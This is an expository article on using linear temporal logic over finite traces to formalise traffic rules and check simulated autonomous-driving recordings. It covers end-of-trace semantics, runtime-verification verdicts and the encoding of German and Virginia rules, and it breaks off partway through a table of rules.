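# Linear temporal logic on finite traces for formalising traffic rules in autonomous driving tests

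## How a driving test becomes a trace that can be checked

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for describing the order of events in a finite sequence. Engineers who test automated driving systems use it to write traffic rules as formulas. A program then checks each formula against a recording of a drive, usually a simulated one, and reports whether the car followed the rule. The language suits rules about order, such as requiring a driver to stop before crossing a line or to wait until another car has left the junction.

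On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, broke a rule of this kind in Austin, Texas, without a crash. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

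Under section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching the bus and "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car on, or the lights go out. The Waymo stopped but then proceeded before any of these happened. A test that checked only for a stop, or only for a collision, would have passed it.

Waymo already knew of a similar fault. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025 with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and "would proceed again before" the bus had switched off its signals. The company traced the behaviour to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the system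 predicted other vehicles' intentions, the software sometimes classed the waiting Waymo car as an obstruction and moved it on. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so counting crashes would not have revealed the fault.

The company validated a fix and installed it everywhere by 17 November, two months before the drive on East Oltorf Street. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete.

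### Staging the drive in a simulator

Road testing is a slow way to find such faults. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), a paper on monitoring driving rules, cites an estimate that automated cars would need 11 billion miles of road testing to show that they are as safe as human drivers on fatalities alone. How often a car meets a school bus loading passengers on the road is also a matter of chance, whereas a tester can place one in a simulator.

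Much academic work uses CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017) for developing, training and validating driving systems. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard research platform that is also widely used in industry. CARLA's server computes the physics and renders the images, while its client, a Python program, builds the scene and controls the other road users and the weather. Writing the client program by hand is tedious, and *CARJAN* (2025), which proposes a visual alternative, reports that a minor scripting error can crash the simulator without a clear diagnosis.

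*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete test of this sort. The testers load one of CARLA's town maps in clear noon weather and place the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, which the system under test drives. In their experiments, the systems tested were two published driving agents, Interfuser and TransFuser++. The testers give the ego vehicle a route but do not otherwise control it, because they want to observe how it drives. Every other vehicle follows a path that the testers fixed in advance, under a simple controller that ignores traffic law.

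Simulated time advances in steps. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that in synchronous mode the server waits for a message from the client before each update. The tester can also fix how much simulated time each update covers. A step of 0.05 seconds, the example in CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*, gives 20 updates per second, the rate Saha and colleagues used in their tests. If the recorder saves one state per update, the sampling rate is 20 hertz (Hz), and a 30-second drive produces 600 states. CARLA's developers warn against steps longer than 0.1 seconds, because the physics then falls out of sync with the simulation. A tester can still record less often than the simulator updates, but the recording will miss whatever happens between saved states.

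CARLA has a built-in recorder that logs the events of a run and plays them back. For rule checking, Saha and colleagues instead store each moment as a scene graph, which represents the vehicles, lanes and signs present and the relations between them. After the run, a program called the evaluator compares the recording with the rule.

A test run can satisfy a rule, violate it, or provide no evidence about it. Many rules divide into a precondition, the situation in which the rule applies, and a postcondition, the behaviour it then requires. The school bus rule applies when the ego vehicle approaches a stopped bus whose signals are on, and it requires the vehicle to stop and wait until one of the three releases. If the precondition never occurs, the run provides no evidence about the rule, however well the car drove. A test suite in which no bus ever stops will therefore report no violations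 of the school bus rule, even though it never tested the rule.

### States, traces and atomic propositions

Each state the evaluator receives consists of whatever the recorder stored about one instant. The trace is the sequence of these states from the start of the run to its end.

The logic does not work on speeds and coordinates directly. It works on atomic propositions, basic statements that are each true or false in a given state. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines them in the same way, as labels or conditions of a single state. Somebody has to choose them and decide where "true" begins. Take a car at a stop sign, with one state recorded per second to keep the example short, and three propositions:

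- *atLine*: the stop line is at most 3 metres ahead of the car.
- *stopped*: the car's speed is below 0.1 metres per second.
- *pastLine*: the front of the car has crossed the line.

| State | Distance to the line | Speed | atLine | stopped | pastLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 m | 6.0 m/s | false | false | false |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 3.0 m/s | true | false | false |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 0 m/s | true | true | false |
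| 3 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | true | false | false |
| 4 | 1.5 m beyond | 3.0 m/s | false | false | true |

A formula can refer only to the last three columns. The car brakes, stops for an instant a metre short of the line, pulls away and enters the junction. At 20 Hz the same four seconds would fill 81 rows, and the stop might occupy only one or two of them. At one state per second the recorder could easily have missed it, and the evaluator would then have reported a violation by a car that did stop. The result also depends on the speed threshold for *stopped*. A car that creeps up to the line at walking pace and never quite halts fails the rule with a threshold of 0.1 metres per second but passes with one of 2 metres per second.

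### Next, eventually, always, until

LTLf joins atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. Four of them carry most traffic rules. Each looks forward from some state of the trace:

- X, "next", refers to the state immediately after. *X stopped* means: in the next recorded state the car is standing. This is true in state 1 of the table.
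- F, "eventually", means now or in some later state. *F pastLine* means: the car gets across the line sooner or later.
- G, "always", covers the present state and every later one. With a proposition *collision*, the formula *G not collision* means: the car never hits anything.
- U, "until", joins two statements. *(not pastLine) U stopped* means: the car stays behind the line until it has come to a stop. The second statement has to come true at some point, and the first has to hold in every state before that.

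The last formula holds for the recording above, evaluated from state 0, because the car is stationary in state 2 and has not crossed the line in state 0 or 1. It would fail if state 2 were deleted. The formula covers only the duty to stop at a stop sign. Texas law also requires a driver who has stopped to yield to a vehicle that is already in the intersection or dangerously close to it. Formalising that duty requires further propositions about the other vehicle.

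None of the four operators measures time in seconds. X moves forward by one state, which is a twentieth of a second in one recording and a whole second in another, so changing the sampling rate can change what a formula containing X means in practice. F sets no deadline earlier than the end of the recording.

### The same states in a different order

A simpler program would check each state of the recording separately and flag any forbidden one. That is enough for collisions and speed limits, but not for the second half of the school bus law. In both recordings below, the car has not yet reached the bus in the first three states and drives past it in the fourth.

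| | First state | Second state | Third state | Fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | moving, signals on | standing, signals on | standing, signals off | moving, signals off |
| Recording B | standing, signals on | moving, signals on | standing, signals off | moving, signals off |

In recording A, the car lawfully approaches, stops, waits for the signals to turn off and drives on. Recording B begins with the car already stopped. It moves forward while the signals are still on, stops again as they turn off, and then leaves. That early start breaks the law and is a shorter version of the mistake on East Oltorf Street.

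Both recordings consist of the same four states in a different order. A program that checks each state on its own must accept every state in recording A, since A is lawful, so it cannot reject B. Counting does not help either, because in each recording the car is standing in two states and the signals are on in two. Moving with the signals on is lawful on the approach but an offence after the stop, and the state does not record which of the two applies.

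A programmer could try to fix this by forbidding any state in which the car is level with the bus while the signals are on. That check would have caught the Waymo in Austin, but it would miss recording B. It would also wrongly flag a driver who was already alongside when the signals came on, although the statute applies to drivers who are approaching. The programmer could instead store a note in the state, "has already stopped for this bus". This works, but the note records history, and the programmer has to invent a new one for every rule, with its own conditions for setting and clearing it.

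LTLf makes the order part of the rule itself. Let *released* be true when the signals are off, the bus is moving or its driver has signalled the car on. The second half of the law then becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{stopped} \wedge \textit{signalsOn}) \rightarrow (\textit{stopped}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{released})\big)$$

The formula means that whenever the car is standing while the bus signals are on, it keeps standing until something releases it. Recording A satisfies this. Recording B violates it from its first state, because the car moves in the second state without having been released. Checking the rule still requires bookkeeping, but software can derive this from the formula as an automaton that reads the trace state by state.

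*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods for making automated cars comply with the law. It gives the same reason for using temporal logics: they can express rules that involve a sequence, such as stopping for a red light before the intersection. Once a rule is in that form, a program can check any recorded behaviour against it.

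### From endless programs to recordings that end

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) as a way to prove computer programs correct. Some programs, such as operating systems, should in principle run forever, so LTL describes infinite sequences of states. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave the version for finite sequences its name and its settled theory in a 2013 conference paper, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Work on driving still cites the two papers together, as *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) does.

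A simulated drive stops after, say, 600 states, so interpreting a formula over an infinite sequence does not fit it. An infinite sequence always has a next state, so a car that has not yet crossed the line may still do so. The last state of a recording has no successor, and whatever F or U requires must have happened by then or the formula is false. Testers want this for manoeuvres with a clear beginning and end, such as overtaking or changing lanes, and *Scene Flow Specifications* recommends LTLf for them for that reason. However, the finite interpretation can also produce a wrong verdict. If the simulation stops while the bus is still loading and the ego vehicle is still waiting behind it, *stopped U released* is false because the recording contains no release, even though the driver has done nothing unlawful.

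## The meaning of a formula on a trace that ends

The verdict against the driver who is still waiting behind the bus follows from a definition only a few lines long. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build every formula from atomic propositions, "not" (¬), "and" (∧), next and until:

$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \mathbf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2$$

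The letter $a$ stands for any atomic proposition. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are shorthand for combinations of "not" and "and". A trace $\pi$ has states numbered from 0 to $n$, and $\pi(i)$ is the set of atomic propositions that are true in state $i$. The notation $\pi, i \models \varphi$ means that the formula $\varphi$ holds at position $i$ of the trace:

- $\pi, i \models a$ if $a$ is in $\pi(i)$.
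- $\pi, i \models \neg\varphi$ if $\varphi$ does not hold at $i$.
- $\pi, i \models \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ if both formulas hold at $i$.
- $\pi, i \models \mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ if $i < n$ and $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$.
- $\pi, i \models \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2$ if there is a position $j$ with $i \le j \le n$ where $\varphi_2$ holds, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

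A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. In the rule for U, $j$ can equal $i$, so *stopped U released* is true in any state where *released* is true, even if the car is moving. LTL on infinite traces has the same five rules without the conditions $i < n$ and $j \le n$.

The remaining operators are abbreviations:

| Operator | Definition | Meaning at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
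| F φ | true U φ | φ holds now or at some later position up to the last |
| G φ | ¬F ¬φ | φ holds now and at every later position up to the last |
| last | ¬X true | there is no next state |
| X<sub>w</sub> φ (weak next) | ¬X ¬φ | if there is a next state, φ holds there |
| φ₁ W φ₂ (weak until) | (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ G φ₁ | φ₁ holds until φ₂ does, or to the end of the trace |

De Giacomo and Vardi's traces have at least one state. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) also allows an empty trace, on which every formula G φ is true and every formula F φ is false. Under that version, a recorder that crashed at the start would leave an empty file that breaks no prohibition, so a tester who adopts it should check for empty files.

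### What happens in the last state

The ordinary X is a strong next, which requires that a next state exists and that the formula holds there. In the last state of a recording, *X stopped* and *X ¬stopped* are therefore both false, whereas on an infinite trace one of them would have to be true. Weak next does not require a next state, so in the last state it is true whatever formula follows it. On infinite traces, strong and weak next are equivalent, and *last* is never true.

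F and G differ at the end of a trace for the same reason. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compare ways of reading LTL on finite traces, and unfold the two operators one state at a time:

$$\mathbf{F}\,\varphi \equiv \varphi \vee \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\varphi \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\varphi \equiv \varphi \wedge \mathbf{X}_w\,\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$$

In the last state of a trace, X F φ is false and X<sub>w</sub> G φ is true. A duty still outstanding when the recording stops therefore counts as broken, while a prohibition not yet broken counts as kept.

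Some familiar LTL formulas have a different meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F *p* ("always eventually *p*") means that *p* holds infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that *p* holds in the last state. This is because "eventually *p*" must be true at every position, including the last, where it can only mean "*p* now". Conversely, if *p* holds in the last state, "eventually *p*" is true at every position. F G *p* ("eventually always *p*") is also equivalent to *p* holding in the last state. If *p* holds from some point to the end, it holds in the last state, and if it holds in the last state, that state is such a point. If an engineer writes "the car always eventually returns to the right-hand lane" as G F *rightLane*, the formula therefore checks only whether the car is in that lane when the recording ends.

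De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting F and G directly inside each other serves no purpose in LTLf. The nesting is still useful with a condition in between, as in G(*a* → F *b*), but even then, rules that look harmless can contradict each other. For example, the rules for two merging lanes might require that every car from the left lane is followed at some point by one from the right, that every car from the right lane is followed at some point by one from the left, and that two cars never merge in the same state. An endless stream of traffic can satisfy all three rules, but a finite recording in which at least one car merges cannot, because no car follows the last one. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali use a formula of this shape in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014) to show how much LTL and LTLf differ.

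People who know temporal logic well also get such formulas wrong. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports several mistakes even among experts. Its surveys spanned three years, and some covered LTLf with audiences that already knew LTL.

### One drive, two recordings

A simplified rule for pedestrian crossings is that whenever a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing ahead, the car eventually stops. Its formula is G(*waiting* → F *stopped*), an instance of the common pattern G(*a* → F *b*). In recording C, the pedestrian appears in state 1, the car stops in state 3, and by state 4 the pedestrian has crossed and the car has moved off.

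| Recording C | waiting | stopped | F stopped | waiting → F stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | false | false | true | true |
| State 1 | true | false | true | true |
| State 2 | true | false | true | true |
| State 3 | true | true | true | true |
| State 4 | false | false | false | true |

A program can fill in the column for F *stopped* from the bottom up, marking an entry true if *stopped* is true in that row or if the entry below is true. The entry for state 4 is false, but no pedestrian is waiting in that state, so the rule is not violated there. Every entry in the last column is true, so the formula holds.

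Recording D shows the same drive, but the recorder started two states earlier and stopped two states earlier.

| Recording D | waiting | stopped | F stopped | waiting → F stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | false | false | false | true |
| State 1 | false | false | false | true |
| State 2 | false | false | false | true |
| State 3 | true | false | false | false |
| State 4 | true | false | false | false |

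Now the formula is false, and the implication first fails at state 3. The car drove in the same way, but the recording ended one state before the car would have stopped.

A car that was about to drive straight over the crossing would have left the same five states. The recording therefore does not contain the answer, and any "pass" or "fail" verdict on it is a guess. A tester with a simulator can often avoid the problem by letting the run continue until the pedestrian has crossed. But every run needs a time limit, since a car that never stops would otherwise never get a verdict, and some obligation may still be open when the limit is reached. Some systems accept the strict reading. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes a motion planner in which a duty still open at the end of the planning horizon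 incurs the same penalty as a broken prohibition.

### Weakening the operators

For the driver behind the school bus the remedy is to change one letter. With weak until, the rule reads

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{stopped} \wedge \textit{signalsOn}) \rightarrow (\textit{stopped}\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{released})\big)$$

and a car that is still standing when the recording ends has kept it. The early start in recording B remains a violation. This is also closer to the statute, which forbids the driver to proceed before a release but does not promise that a release will come. The cost is that a car which never moves again, even after the bus has gone, satisfies the formula as well. If testers care about that, they need a separate rule.

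The same change would ruin the pedestrian rule. F *stopped* is short for *true U stopped*, and *true W stopped* is true of every trace, so the weakened rule would demand nothing. Weak until suits rules that forbid something until an event occurs, whereas a duty to act needs a deadline before it can be weakened sensibly. Suppose the car must stop within two states:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\textit{waiting} \rightarrow (\textit{stopped} \vee \mathbf{X}_w(\textit{stopped} \vee \mathbf{X}_w\,\textit{stopped}))\big)$$

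Recordings C and D both satisfy this formula. D satisfies it because the recording ends before the deadline. If D had run for one more state with the car still moving, the formula would have been false. The drawback is that such formulas can get long. Each X moves forward only one state, so a three-second deadline at 20 Hz takes 60 nested operators.

### Formulas that do not depend on the ending

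Many LTL tools assume infinite traces. To use them on finite traces, researchers often added a special event, *end*, which repeats for ever after the run finishes while every other proposition is false. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali showed that this method can give wrong answers but is correct for a large class of formulas, which they call insensitive to infiniteness. A formula is insensitive if, for every finite trace, it holds on that trace exactly when it holds, as an ordinary LTL formula, on the trace followed by endless repetitions of *end*. Software can test this automatically by translating the formula into a version that refers explicitly to *end*, then using an LTL reasoner to check whether the original and the translation agree on all traces extended in this way. Negations and conjunctions of insensitive formulas are also insensitive, so a rule book made of insensitive rules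 is itself insensitive.

De Giacomo and colleagues ran the test on the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. Seventeen passed, including G(*a* → F *b*) and the precedence pattern ¬*b* W *a*, which means "no *b* before the first *a*". The pattern that failed was G(*a* ≡ X ¬*b*), where ≡ means "exactly when". It was meant to express that tasks *a* and *b* never occur next to each other. On a finite trace, the strong next requires a successor, so the formula also forbids *a* as the last task. None of the earlier papers on DECLARE mentioned this when describing the pattern. Replacing X with X<sub>w</sub> fixes this.

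Whether a traffic rule is sensitive to the imaginary ending can depend on which of two opposite propositions the author chose. G *onRoad*, "the car is always on the road", is sensitive because *onRoad* becomes false once the ending begins, while G ¬*offRoad* expresses the same rule and is insensitive. The weak version of the school bus rule is sensitive for a similar reason. If a car waits until the recording ends, *stopped* becomes false in the imaginary ending although no release has come. Replacing *stopped* with ¬*moving* throughout makes the rule insensitive. It is therefore safer to name the forbidden event when writing rules for an LTL tool. De Giacomo and colleagues note that their all-false ending suits propositions about actions, and that an alternative, repeating the last state for ever, suits propositions about the state of the world.

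Insensitivity ensures that an LTL tool and the LTLf definition give the same verdict, even when that verdict is unfair. The driver in recording D still fails the rule. G(*waiting* → F *stopped*) is false on D with or without the endless ending, because no stop follows in either case.

### Verdicts other than true and false

Runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour while it runs or from its logs, handles this more directly by allowing an inconclusive verdict. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart treat the recording as the beginning of an unknown infinite trace. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This works well for a rule such as the stop-sign formula, *(not pastLine) U stopped*. The verdict is inconclusive while the car approaches, then becomes permanently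 true if the car stops or permanently false if it crosses the line first.

For the pedestrian rule, every finite recording is inconclusive, including C and D, because any recording can continue either with a pedestrian for whom the car never stops or with the car stopping for everyone. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) names a wide range of formulas for which no prefix is ever conclusive. Using three values also rules out the simple table-filling method, because the verdict on a formula no longer follows from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first state arrives, *p* and ¬*p* are both inconclusive, yet *p* ∨ ¬*p* is true. In the worst case, the checking program grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although Bauer and colleagues found that almost all the monitors they built from a standard collection of specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions in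 total.

In their 2008 report, the same three researchers split the verdict "inconclusive" in two. Their logic, RV-LTL, gives "true" and "false" in the same cases as the three-valued method. In all other cases, it evaluates the formula by the ordinary finite-trace rules and gives the result as "presumably true" or "presumably false". The verdict is "presumably true" for recording C, which has no duty outstanding, and "presumably false" for recording D.

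| Way of reading G(waiting → F stopped) | Recording C | Recording D |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf | true | false |
| Three-valued | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Four-valued (RV-LTL) | presumably true | presumably false |
| Weak view of a truncated trace | true | true |
| Strong view of a truncated trace | false | false |

The last two rows show an earlier proposal by Eisner and colleagues, which Bauer and colleagues review. Under the weak view, we assume that the missing future would meet whatever the formula still requires. Under the strong view, a formula holds only if the recording already guarantees it, so no recording can satisfy a G formula of this kind, because a violation might always follow.

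Bauer and colleagues judge these schemes by four maxims. Strong next should require a next state, except in the trivial case of a formula that is always true. Negating a formula should reverse its verdict. A checker should not give a final verdict that some continuation could overturn, and it should give one as soon as no continuation can. LTLf's two verdicts break both maxims about continuations. The three-valued method breaks the maxim about negation, because the opposite of "inconclusive" is still "inconclusive". RV-LTL meets all four, but the tester has to decide whether to extend a "presumably false" run, discard it or count it as a failure.

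These schemes assume that the system runs for ever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues adapted the four verdicts to runs that will end at some unknown point, and called them temporarily or permanently true or false. Recording C is temporarily true on their definition, and recording D is temporarily false. Once somebody declares the run over, no continuations are left, so each verdict becomes permanent and recording D is a violation again. The extra verdicts help only if the tester can tell a drive that has finished from one that the recorder cut short, and a list of states does not contain that information. A tester could log it separately, for example by noting whether the car reached its destination or the simulator reached its time limit.

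*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that works in a similar way. While a recording is open, the monitor reports an unfulfilled obligation as not yet violated, and a G formula can become true only when the recording ends.

Knowledge of the system can settle some open cases earlier. In his overview *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, Leucker describes a predictive reading that considers only the continuations a model of the system allows. A car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot stop within two metres, so if it is that close to a stop line, a monitor with a model of braking could report the violation before the car crosses. If the model leaves out something the real system can do, a "permanent" verdict may be wrong.

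### What LTLf can express

De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf formula into first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is", applied to the positions of a trace and their order. The pedestrian rule becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\textit{waiting}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(x \le y \wedge \textit{stopped}(y))\big)$$

which means that for every position with a waiting pedestrian there is a position, the same or later, where the car is stopped. A translation in the other direction also exists, so the two languages can express exactly the same properties of finite traces.

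Regular expressions give a second description of the same class. They define sets of sequences by choice, concatenation and repetition, and every finite automaton has an equivalent regular expression. LTLf has the same expressive power as star-free expressions, which drop the repetition operator (the "star") but may use complement, meaning "every sequence except these". LTLf can therefore express only part of what finite automata can check.

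The standard example of a property that no LTLf formula can express is "the trace has an even number of states". A short regular expression can express it, *(true; true)\**, which means two arbitrary states repeated any number of times. A first-order formula can refer to single positions, but parity requires a statement about a set of positions, namely that some set contains the first position and every other one after it, but not the last.

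Traffic law does not seem to need this. LTLf can express counting up to a fixed number; for example, ¬F(*laneChange* ∧ X F *laneChange*) means that *laneChange* is true in at most one state. The zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns, does not require parity, because whose turn it is depends only on which lane the previous car came from. Let *left* be true in the state where a car from the left lane merges, and *right* likewise for the right lane. The formula G(*left* → X<sub>w</sub>(¬*left* W *right*)), together with its mirror image and a ban on simultaneous merging, expresses the alternation. Esterle and colleagues include a zipper rule among those they check in LTLf. Alternate-side parking depends on whether the date is odd or even, but the recorder can store that as an atomic proposition, so this rule needs no counting along the trace either.

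For properties that do need repetition, De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting at the current position matches ρ and that φ holds where the stretch ends. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every such stretch. The pedestrian rule becomes [*true\**](*waiting* → ⟨*true\**⟩*stopped*), and "the number of states is even" becomes ⟨*(true; true)\**⟩*end*, where *end* now means that no states are left. LDLf can express every property that a finite automaton can check, and a program can translate any LTLf formula into LDLf in time proportional to the formula's length.

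The extension can also express rules as procedures. Patrizi's lecture slides, *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give the example of a robot that needs new permission each time it enters a restricted area. The LDLf formula describes one full cycle, in which the robot stays outside, gets permission and enters, and then repeats that cycle. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues also use LDLf for rules that take effect when another rule has been permanently broken. Such a rule refers to the set of recordings that can still be completed lawfully, and LTLf formulas cannot always describe that set. The duty to stop after a collision is a rule of this kind, but it is simple enough to write in LTLf as G(*collision* → F *stopped*).

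Deciding whether some trace satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, so moving to LDLf does not make reasoning harder in theory. A computer can solve the problem with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the formula, but the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within such a limit, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness for LTLf by encoding planning problems as formulas, so that a formula is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. This difficulty matters when checking whether a rule book contradicts itself or whether one rule already follows from another.

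Checking a single recording takes much less computation. For the pedestrian rule, a program fills in a table with a row for each time step and a column for each of five formulas: *waiting*, *stopped*, F *stopped*, the implication and the whole rule. A 30-second drive recorded at 20 Hz gives 3,000 entries, each of which depends only on its own row and the row below.

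## From the wording of a traffic law to a formula

A program can check a 30-second recording in a few thousand simple steps. Writing the formula takes a person far longer, because legislators write traffic codes for readers who already know what overtaking is and when a gap is too short. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set out a procedure for this work and applied it to the rules for dual carriageways in the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrsordnung* (StVO). It has three steps:

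1. Find a rule in the text and split it into a precondition and a postcondition. If the text gives no precondition, the rule applies always.
2. Look for exceptions elsewhere in the code, negate each one and add it to the precondition.
3. Break both halves down into atomic propositions or into further rules.

The result has the form G(precondition → postcondition).

### Passing on the right

Section 5(1) of the StVO allows drivers to overtake only on the left. Neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind it, defines overtaking. An earlier formalisation took the word to mean changing lane, passing and returning to the first lane, but German courts count passing alone. Esterle and colleagues follow the courts. A car passes another on the right if it is first behind the other car, then to its right, then in front of it:

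$$\textit{behind} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,(\textit{behind}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\textit{right}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{inFront}))$$

The postcondition is the negation of this formula. The exceptions come from other paragraphs of the code. Traffic on the right may go faster in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway, in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas except on motorways. Negated and joined, they give the precondition:

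$$\neg\textit{divergingLane} \wedge \neg\textit{accelerationLane} \wedge \neg\textit{dense} \wedge (\neg\textit{builtUp} \vee \textit{motorway})$$

The last bracket contains an exception to an exception. Without the bracket, the usual order of operations would apply the rule to every state on a motorway, including those in dense traffic. The code also lets vehicles in a deceleration lane pass slow traffic "at a moderate speed", but the formula has no separate proposition for this.

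All of this is codification, which means expressing the structure of the law in logic. Concretization is the separate task of deciding what each proposition means in a recording. For example, Esterle and colleagues found no official figure for dense traffic that a car could use, so they chose eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres. Another rule requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so they used that figure for cars as well.

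The same codification can need different thresholds on different roads. In the rule for zipper merging, one proposition is true when the remaining length of the ending lane is below a threshold. This threshold was 55 metres for a German road and 20 metres for a Chinese one, because the German lane starts to narrow much earlier.

Mistakes in codification can be hard to see. The passing formula does not strictly require the car ever to be on the right, because U is satisfied if its second part is true immediately, even if its first part is never true. If the recorder samples so rarely that the car is behind in one state and in front in the next, a lawful pass on the left also satisfies the formula.

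One way to find errors in the formulas is to check them against recordings of human drivers. Esterle and colleagues did this with INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic, reasoning that a violation rate close to 100 per cent probably means the formula is wrong. They found faulty predicates and corrected them. In the final version, about 1 per cent of vehicles at the German merge broke the zipper rule, and more than 2 per cent did at the Chinese one. The German drivers were too close to the car ahead for about 8 per cent of the time. That is many more violations than an earlier study had found, because the new concretization of "safe distance" includes one second of reaction time.

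### Computing propositions from a scene graph

A program can evaluate *dense* from the positions of the vehicles alone. To evaluate a proposition such as "a red light controls the ego vehicle's lane", it also needs a link between the light and the car, which a list of detected objects does not contain. Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM), a framework that researchers at the University of Virginia presented in 2024, takes such links from a scene graph. Toledo's doctoral dissertation, *SD4AS* (2025), describes SGSM in detail.

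Each node of the graph has a type, such as car, lane or stop sign, and may have attributes such as speed or colour. Each edge has a direction and a label, such as *isIn* or *controlsTrafficOf*. One node always stands for the ego vehicle. SGSM's query language, Scene Graph Language (SGL), has three basic operations on a set of nodes *S*:

- relSet(*S*, *r*) follows every edge labelled *r* that starts in *S* and returns the nodes at the other end.
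- relSetR(*S*, *r*) follows the same edges backwards, from their end to their start.
- filterByAttr(*S*, *m*, *f*) keeps the nodes in *S* whose attribute *m* passes the test *f*.

In symbols, with *E* for the set of edges, the first is

$$\text{relSet}(S, r) = \{\,v' : v \in S,\ (v, v') \in E,\ \text{rel}(v, v') = r\,\}$$

These operations return sets, but LTLf needs propositions that are true or false. SGL therefore forms propositions by comparing the size of a set with a number. Most of them test whether the set is non-empty.

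The proposition *hasStop* means that a stop sign or stop line controls the ego vehicle's lane. In one of Toledo's simulated drives, a driving system called TCP approaches a junction. At 9.5 seconds the graph contains the car and its lane, Lane 2. By 21 seconds a stop line has come into range, and a *controlsTrafficOf* edge runs from it to Lane 2.

| Step | Query | At 9.5 s | At 21 s |
|---|---|---|---|
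| Lanes the car is in | relSet(Ego, *isIn*) | {Lane 2} | {Lane 2} |
| Stop signs and lines | filterByAttr(all nodes, *kind*, stop sign or line) | empty | {stop line} |
| Lanes they control | relSet(stop signs and lines, *controlsTrafficOf*) | empty | {Lane 2} |
| Lanes in both sets | intersection of rows 1 and 3 | empty | {Lane 2} |
| *hasStop* | is the intersection non-empty? | false | true |

The proposition *isStopped* needs one query, which keeps the ego node if its speed is below a small threshold. At 9.5 seconds the car is travelling at 10 miles per hour, so the query returns an empty set and *isStopped* is false.

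The project's code page, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, lists 14 propositions built from 19 such queries. The researchers combine them into nine rules based on sections of the Virginia driving code:

| | Section | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2-804 | Keep out of the opposing lane | G ¬*isOppLane* |
| 2 | 46.2-802 | Stay on the road | G ¬*isOffRoad* |
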